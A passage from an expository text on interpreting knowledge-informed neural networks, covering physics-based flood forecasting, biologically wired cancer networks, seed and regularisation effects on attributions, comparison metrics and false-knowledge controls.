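- **Physics-only:** the same kind of water-balance model without the correction.

In simplified form, the water-balance models update the level $h_i$ at each point by

$$h_i(t+1)=h_i(t)+\frac{\text{inflow}-\text{outflow}+\text{rain}}{\Omega_i}$$

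where $\Omega_i$ is the storage area. The flow from a neighbouring point $j$ is $cK\psi(h_j-h_i+b)$, where $\psi$ is an increasing function. If $j$ is the sea, a storm surge raises $h_j$, and the slope of the next level at $i$ with respect to $h_j$ is $cK\psi'/\Omega_i$. This is positive whenever $c$, $K$ and $\psi'$ are, so the canal responds to the surge before any training.

The researchers divided each forecast peak among rain, surge and tide using exact Shapley attributions, which they computed from predictions for all eight combinations of the three drivers, not from gradients. The reference forecast had no rain, no surge and a typical tidal range. The table shows the 90th percentile of the attributions for Miami-Dade in 2019.

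| Attribution | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Surge at tidal gauges, Scenario GNN | 1.21 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Surge at tidal gauges, three models with physics | 6.74–12.47 cm | 4.95–6.32 cm |
| Rain at rain-sensitive gauges, all four models | 0.47–1.74 cm | At most 0.15 cm |

In the models with physics, surge attributions were of similar size before and after training, even though the untrained copies were useless as forecasters. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average level, the three untrained models with physics scored between −1.05 and 0.03, while repeating the last observed level scored 0.755. A large surge attribution at a tidal gauge is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how surges affect the canals.

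The rain attributions do appear to come from training. Zheng and colleagues checked them on a simulated coastal drainage network, where they could rerun the same storm with different rain or surge and calculate the true Shapley values. They ranked 207 points by the effect of rain and compared each model's ranking with the simulator's.

| | Rank correlation | Average error in rain attribution |
|---|---|---|
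| Scenario GNN | 0.94 | −3.0 cm |
| Hybrid | 0.94 | −8.0 cm |
| Physics + residual | 0.83 | −13.6 cm |
| Physics-only | 0.77 | −14.5 cm |
| Untrained copies | 0.15–0.39 | −48.4 to −48.2 cm |

A model that ignored rain would have an average error of about −48.5 cm, so the untrained copies barely responded to it. After training, the models with the most built-in physics had the least accurate rain attributions. Unstable training may partly explain this, since all three runs of the physics + residual model and two of the three physics-only runs stopped early.

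Built-in physics did not give correct surge attributions on the simulated network either. The two water-balance models ranked the points slightly better than the others, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.29, but their untrained copies reached 0.13 and 0.17. All four trained models had average absolute errors of 2.28 to 2.33 cm, compared with 2.36 cm for a model that ignored surge. The structure let surge enter the drainage network, but the trained models' responses faded close to the outlet, while the simulated effect travelled far inland.

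Zheng and colleagues used only one untrained copy of each architecture, so it is unclear how much the untrained attributions depend on the random starting weights. The architectures also differ in more than the physics built into them, so comparing the Scenario GNN with the others does not isolate the effect of the injected knowledge.

### Networks wired according to biological pathways

Biologists often build networks whose hidden units stand for genes and pathways, which are groups of molecules that work together in a cell. P-NET, a prominent example, predicts whether a prostate cancer has spread. Each gene's unit receives three inputs, which record mutations, extra copies and missing copies of the gene. Further layers connect genes to pathways, and pathways to broader processes. *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2024) explains that P-NET multiplies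 its weights by a matrix of zeros and ones, which removes connections that biologists have not documented.

This wiring can affect explanations before training. Suppose a gene feeds $K$ pathways, and each pathway feeds the output directly. Without nonlinear units, the gene's slope is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_kw_k$$

If the starting weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, this slope has variance $K\sigma^4$. A gene in four pathways therefore typically has twice the saliency of a gene in one, even before the network is trained.

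In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) found that the wiring still matters after training. They studied DeepLIFT importance scores for P-NET's hidden units. Like integrated gradients, DeepLIFT measures changes from a reference input, but at each unit it divides the change in output by the change in input instead of using a derivative.

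They first retrained P-NET 50 times with different random starting weights. The networks predicted about equally well, and many scores stayed similar, but a substantial number changed. In two layers, the top-ranked unit in the published network usually came second in the retrained ones. Scores were much less stable in DTox, a similar network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic. Their correlation between two training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so one run's scores could be almost the reverse of another's.

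To measure the influence of the wiring, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on two kinds of artificial data. In one, every input predicted the outcome perfectly, so no gene should have scored higher than another. In the other, they shuffled the patients' outcomes, so there was nothing real to learn. In both cases, some units consistently scored higher than others across training runs. With shuffled outcomes, the scores were about as large as those from the real data and correlated with them at 0.48. Units reachable from more of the network tended to score higher. P-NET already adjusts its scores for each unit's number of direct connections, but this did not remove the bias.

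As a correction, the researchers subtracted the scores obtained on shuffled data from the original scores. The androgen receptor gene, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, kept a high score. TP53, a gene involved in many cancers, fell below zero. In data on four types of cancer, the correlations between the scores for different cancers fell from 0.55–0.83 to between −0.02 and 0.47. Esser-Skala and Fortelny take this to mean that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. But subtracting one noisy score from another also lowers correlations, and the correction could hide a well-connected gene that matters.

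### Can the data overrule the wiring?

Later work suggests that they can when the signal is strong. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) split real patients into two random groups and made mutations of one gene more common in one group. Whenever P-NET distinguished the groups better than chance, it ranked that gene first. When it did not, the ranking meant little. Even with no difference between the groups, the chosen gene ranked higher if its mutations were more common.

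The explanations can also miss a real signal. In another simulation, some genes differed between the groups in their average values, and others differed only in how they varied together. As the difference in averages grew, the share of the second kind of gene that P-NET recovered fell from 0.8 to 0.6, although the signal in those genes had not changed.

Miller and colleagues also added inherited gene variants to the tumour data. BRCA2, a gene known to influence the spread of prostate cancer, rose from 388th to 78th of 4,854 genes, but the predictions did not improve. When P-NET used only the inherited variants, BRCA2 ranked first but the predictions were poor, so that ranking deserves little trust by the standard of the simulations.

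Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, tested the effect of mistaken wiring by adding 100 random connections to a cell-signaling network. They trained 50 networks for each combination of three datasets and three strengths of weight decay, then compared the weights on the false connections with those on the documented ones. In seven of the nine combinations, training shrank the weights on the false connections more.

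Both exceptions came from one immune-cell dataset, with the two weaker weight decay settings. One of those settings gave the best predictions for that dataset, so tuning for accuracy could leave false connections in place. Training also cannot restore a connection that the designers left out.

Accurate predictions are weak evidence that the wiring is right. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) found that randomly wired networks predicted at least as well as biologically wired ones when both had the same share of connections missing. In *DeePathNet* (2024), documented pathways helped to classify breast cancer subtypes, but predictions of drug response and cancer type were similar with randomly altered pathways. A unit labelled "DNA repair" can therefore receive a high importance score in an accurate network even if its connections have nothing to do with DNA repair.

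Researchers can easily mistake relationships built into a network for ones it learned from data. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* (2023) notes that explanations often confirm known relationships, which researchers then present as evidence that a model is biologically plausible. This evidence is weak if the designers built those relationships into the network.

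*Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025) discusses the instability of these explanations and lists weight decay and restricting weights to positive values among common training strategies. Positive weights may make explanations more consistent, but partly by fixing the signs in advance.

### What comes from the designer and what from the data

If every network with a given structure shows the same property in its explanations, trained or not, that property comes from the designer.

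| Structure | Fixed by the designer | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Removed input | A slope of zero for that input | How the other inputs share its effect |
| Monotonic design | The sign of the slope | Its size, within the shapes the design allows |
| Exact symmetry | How the gradient changes when the input is rotated or rearranged | Which features matter for a given input |
| Water balance | Which points exchange water, and in which direction a higher level pushes it | The strength and reach of the response |
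| Biological wiring | Which connections can exist | Which of them stay strong |

The properties left to training can depend on the random starting weights and the network's structure as well as the data. When several sets of weights fit the data equally well, the starting weights can determine which set training reaches, as the retrained P-NET and DTox networks show. The structure can also make some results more likely without guaranteeing them, as it does for well-connected genes.

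Subtracting an untrained network's attribution from a trained one's does not isolate the contribution of the data, because training can replace the initial response instead of adding to it. In Miami-Dade, for example, training could have produced all 7 cm of a model's surge attribution, even if the untrained copy's attribution was 5 cm.

If the bank uses a monotonic network, the negative slope for profit in a firm's explanation reflects the analysts' rule. The data can still influence how steep that slope is compared with the slopes for cash and debt.

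## Separating the effect of knowledge from other causes

Suppose the bank trains one network with its rule about profit and another without it, and the two networks give different explanations for the same refused loan. The rule may have caused the difference, but the informed network may also have started from different random weights, had a stronger weight penalty or predicted more accurately, and each of these can change an explanation by itself. As with profit and advertising in the earlier credit example, several sets of slopes often fit the data equally well, so anything that affects training can change which set the network learns.

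### How much explanations vary between training runs

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then measured how many of the most important features were shared by the explanations of networks that had similar accuracy and predicted the same class for an input. Networks with different initial weights generally shared the fewest features, for both plain input gradients and integrated gradients. The differences between the sources of randomness were clear on tabular data but smaller on images.

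*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares the SHAP values of models that made the same predictions. The measure of agreement is rank correlation, which is 1 if two models rank the features identically and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. It averaged 0.827 between linear models, 0.717 between tree models and 0.552 between neural networks. It was below 0.5 in 34.4% of the comparisons between neural networks.

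Integrated gradients looked steadier in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which ranked genes by importance on a scale from 0 to 1. With one set of prior knowledge about how genes interact, a typical gene's rank had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.11 across training seeds, compared with 0.278 for unrelated rankings. That is still a lot for anyone reading a list of top genes, since a standard deviation of 0.10 is 100 places among 1,000 genes.

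How much explanations vary between training runs also depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, 2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model for each task, using different seeds, and kept copies that were equally accurate. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network to the input words, and correlated each copy's explanation with the average of the others. When every sentence in one class contained the name "John" and every sentence in the other contained "James", the correlation was close to 1. When a random word replaced "James", it fell to about 0.7 for that class, although a network can still solve this task perfectly. Researchers therefore have to retrain their own networks to estimate normal variation, rather than use an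 estimate from another dataset.

Retrained networks may also fall into distinct groups. Kaden, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*, trained 100 small networks on each of three datasets and grouped those of similar accuracy by how they ranked the features. The networks for each dataset formed two or three groups. If researchers train only one informed and one uninformed network, the two may fall into different groups by chance.

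Coarser summaries can be more stable than heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that heatmaps can vary between seeds, but its measures, which correlate scores for whole image regions, changed little when the networks were retrained.

### Regularisation can change explanations at equal accuracy

A weight penalty can change explanations even when training involves no randomness. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 penalty strengths and 100 splits of the data. Logistic regression with a weight penalty has a single best solution, so models fitted on the same split can differ only because of the penalty's strength.

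Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. The average cosine similarity of their explanations was 0.948 between two strongly penalised models, 0.883 between two weakly penalised ones and 0.830 between one of each. The lists of the 50 most important genes at the two ends of the penalty range had only about 34 genes in common. One gene, HMGCS2, was on the list for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits and never on the list for weakly penalised ones.

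In the bankruptcy study, the weight penalty and the accuracy both changed along with the knowledge. Accuracy matters because the slopes of a network that has learned little from the data still depend heavily on its starting weights. Any change that helps the network learn will alter those slopes, whether or not the change involves knowledge.

### What each measure of change misses

Let $a$ and $b$ be the attributions that two networks give to the same $n$ features. Researchers can compare them in several ways:

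- **Euclidean distance**, $\lVert a-b\rVert$, measures how far the numbers have moved. It can be small even when the most important feature has changed, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, point out.
- **Cosine similarity**, $a\cdot b/(\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert)$, is 1 if the attributions have the same proportions and −1 if every sign is reversed. It misses changes in overall size, and a few large attributions can dominate it.
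- **Rank correlation** equals $1-6\sum_i d_i^2/\big(n(n^2-1)\big)$ when there are no ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. It also misses changes in size, and it misses changes of sign if the ranking uses absolute values. A swap at the bottom of the list counts as much as one at the top.
- **Top-$k$ overlap** is the share of the $k$ most important features that the networks have in common. It misses the order of those features and everything below them. Two random lists share $k/n$ on average, so an overlap of 0.5 means little if $k$ is half of $n$.

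Some studies replace top-$k$ overlap with the Jaccard index, which was used earlier to compare rules and gives lower values. Two lists of 50 genes with 34 in common have an overlap of 0.68 but a Jaccard index of 0.52.

To see how the measures can disagree, suppose the uninformed network assigns attributions of −4, −3, 2 and 1 to profit, cash, debt and age. The table compares these invented numbers with four possible results from an informed network and ranks features by absolute value.

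| Informed network | Distance | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−8, −6, 4, 2) | 5.48 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−3, −4, 2, 1) | 1.41 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 1 |
| (−4, −3, −2, 1) | 4 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| (−4, −1, 2, 3) | 2.83 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the first row, every attribution has doubled, and only the distance reflects this. In the third row, debt now lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it, but neither rank correlation nor top-2 overlap reflects the change.

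Two other measures suit knowledge about slopes. The share of wrong signs is the proportion of inputs at which a feature's slope contradicts the rule. It tests a monotonicity rule directly, but it counts a slope of 0.001 in the wrong direction the same as a slope of 5. For ALE, researchers can compare the heights of the two centred curves, $A_k$ and $B_k$, in each bin $k$:

$$\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,(A_k-B_k)^2}$$

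where $w_k$ is the share of the data in the bin. Without these weights, a few extreme firms could determine the result. Even with them, the distance misses changes in slope that cancel out across firms.

Averages over many pairs of networks can also mislead. When Bensmail repeatedly trained a deep network on the tumour data, most runs agreed, but a minority gave explanations pointing in the opposite direction. An average cosine does not reveal such a minority, so studies should also report the spread.

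### Agreement within groups and across them

The numbers in this example are invented. The bank trains ten networks with its rule about profit and ten without it. It explains all twenty networks' predictions for the same firms and calculates the rank correlation between the explanations for every pair of networks.

| Pair | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two uninformed networks | 0.80 |
| Two informed networks | 0.82 |
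| One informed and one uninformed | 0.55 |

If the rule had no effect, an informed and an uninformed network would agree about as well as two networks of the same kind, at around 0.81. Their agreement is 0.26 lower, and retraining does not explain this difference.

The 0.55 alone would not show this. If the same networks had averaged 0.56 within each group, the gap would be 0.01, and adding the rule would have changed the explanations hardly more than choosing a new seed. This is realistic, since agreement between Thackshanaramana's neural networks was only 0.552.

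In the same study, neural networks and tree models agreed with each other at a correlation of 0.509. The baseline for interpreting this low correlation is the agreement between models of the same kind, which averaged 0.63 across the two kinds. Agreement between the two kinds was therefore only about 0.13 lower than agreement within them.

The bank also needs to know whether a gap could have arisen by chance. Its 190 pairs are not independent, because each network appears in 19 of them. A permutation test avoids this problem by randomly relabeling the networks as informed or uninformed, recalculating the gap, and counting how often the new gap is at least as large as the real one. Six networks can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so with three seeds per condition the test cannot give a p-value below 0.1. With four seeds per condition there are 35 ways, and the lowest possible p-value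 is 0.03.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind for input gradients. It compares networks wired according to a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, from a fly's visual system with ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same task. The average cosine between gradients was 0.14 for two connectome-based networks, −0.08 for two convolutional networks of the same size, and about −0.005 for one of each. The mean of the two same-type figures is therefore less than 0.04 above the mixed-type figure, and even networks with identical wiring had very different gradients. Dhawan also warns that the two types differ in more than their wiring, including their memory of earlier frames, how they share parameters, and how long they trained.

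### What to hold constant

When informed networks produce different explanations from uninformed ones, researchers have to rule out other differences between the networks before they can attribute the gap to the injected knowledge.

As with ALE, explanations for both groups should use the same inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) used SHAP to explain 50 models that differed only in their training seed. The models' rankings were inconsistent for 23% of feature pairs when the test data was the same, and for 37% when it also varied. The paper's simulations show that rankings become less stable as features become more correlated, which is a concern for financial ratios that overlap as much as those in the bankruptcy study.

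The explanation method may itself be random. SHAP often estimates its values from a random sample of background data. Expected gradients also uses sampling, but saliency and gradient times input do not. Hwang and colleagues give an example in which two runs of SHAP on the same credit model and the same applicant shared no top-three features. They recommend separate seeds for the model and the explainer, so that researchers can vary one while holding the other fixed.

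Starting each informed network from the same weights as an uninformed counterpart removes one source of noise. The comparison still needs several such pairs, because the effect of the knowledge may depend on the starting weights.

The bank can give both groups the same weight penalty, but this does not fully match their regularisation, because a gradient penalty also tends to make a network smoother. To control for this, the bank can train a third group of networks with a penalty that treats steep slopes equally in either direction, set so that the slopes are about as steep on average as in the informed networks. If this group's explanations change in the same way, smoothing is a more likely cause than knowledge.

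Researchers can match accuracy by keeping only networks whose accuracy falls within a chosen range. Apicella and colleagues repeated their analysis with tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points below the best network's accuracy. However, matching can remove part of a real effect. If knowledge improves the explanations by helping the network learn a pattern it would otherwise miss, a comparison at equal accuracy may show little change. Reporting results both with and without matching therefore helps.

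When designers build knowledge into the architecture, the comparison also needs several untrained copies of the network. In the flood study, the explanations of such copies already attributed part of the canal levels to storm surges. Untrained copies are less useful when the knowledge is added as a penalty, because a penalty has no effect until training begins.

### Injecting false knowledge

Even when all these are matched, the injected knowledge might help for reasons unrelated to its content. A false-knowledge control tests this by injecting random or incorrect knowledge in the same way.

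Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, applied this control to language models. The systems they tested look up facts about the people, places or terms in a text and add these facts to the model's input. Fu and colleagues replaced the matching facts with random ones from the same source, and then with numerical noise. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

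| System and task | No added facts | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| ERNIE, classifying entities | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| LUKE, answering questions | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |

From the first two columns alone, a reader would conclude that the facts caused the improvement. The scores in the first column come from earlier papers, so differences in training may also explain part of the improvement. The other scores are averages over five runs.

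Fu and colleagues suspect that the models treated the added facts as noise, and that the noise helped as varied training data does. They report that matching knowledge did better than random knowledge once they used a smaller, cleaner set of concepts. They measured task performance and did not examine explanations.

*Sparsity is All You Need* later used a similar control, the randomly wired biological networks mentioned earlier, and did examine explanations. Random wiring gave significantly better predictions in 3 of 15 models. To check whether this was due to chance, the researchers repeated the random wiring 30 times for five of the models. DeepKEGG's 100 most important features included 21 known tumour-related ones with the real pathways and 20 with random ones. Finding known disease genes is therefore weak evidence that the injected pathways improved an explanation.

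The researchers also compared how the real and random versions ranked the features. The rank correlation was 0.4 for one model and 0.56 for another, which they interpret as substantial agreement. As in the invented example, interpreting these figures requires a baseline, which is the correlation between retrained copies with the same wiring. If that correlation is 0.9, the pathways had a large effect on the rankings, but if it is 0.5, they may have had almost none.

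The bank could create a false rule by reversing its own or by applying it to randomly chosen ratios, keeping the penalty strength and the number of constrained features the same. The slopes of the constrained features can't be used to tell which rule is true, because the penalty enforces either one. Predictions for new firms and the slopes of unconstrained features are more informative. If true and false rules change the slopes of the unconstrained features equally, the rule's content probably didn't cause the change.

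### When training has already used the explanation

Low saliency on the coloured patch in a skin photograph is some evidence that the network ignores the patch, if training did not penalise that saliency. If training did penalise it, low saliency may show only that the penalty worked. The network could still use the patch while its gradients there stay close to zero at the training images, as in the earlier example with black and white squares.

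Penalizing saliency on a patch makes low saliency there weaker evidence that a network ignores the patch. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of the networks ignore the patch and half use it. Without a penalty, 90% of those that ignore it and 10% of those that use it have low saliency there. Observing low saliency then raises the probability that a network ignores the patch from 50% to 90%. If the penalty produces low saliency in all the networks that ignore the patch and in 95% of those that use it, the same observation raises the probability only to 51%.

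Integrated gradients has the same problem because it uses the same kind of derivatives. Occlusion is a better check because it doesn't use them. People can also deliberately alter a network's explanations while leaving its predictions nearly the same, which is another reason to test the predictions directly.

The most direct test of whether a network relies on a feature is to change the feature and observe the prediction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this idea to build a score in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They started with images that lacked a suspicious signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and that the network had not assigned to the class linked to that signal. They then added the signal and measured the share of images that the network switched to that class. They treated a network as relying on the signal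 if this share was above 0.85, and as relying on none of the tested signals if every share was below 0.1.

They compared feature attributions, including input gradients and integrated gradients, with this reference score and found that attributions could wrongly suggest that a network relied on a signal. Explanations can therefore be unreliable evidence even when they were not used in training.

For the skin cancer network, researchers could add patches to photographs of cancers and count how many predictions change to benign. The bank could raise the profit of firms it held back from training and count how often the predicted risk rises. Several of the ratios contain profit, so the bank should change the profit figure in each firm's accounts and recalculate all the ratios. Raising one ratio alone could produce a combination that no real firm could have.

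This test only covers features that someone thinks to change. Data in which a shortcut is absent or reversed and simulations with known slopes provide other checks. Retraining without a feature shows whether accurate predictions require it, but not whether the original network used it.

If the architecture guarantees that risk never rises with profit, changing profit alone will always give the expected result, even if the rule is wrong, so the bank has to compare the network's predictions with what happens to new firms.
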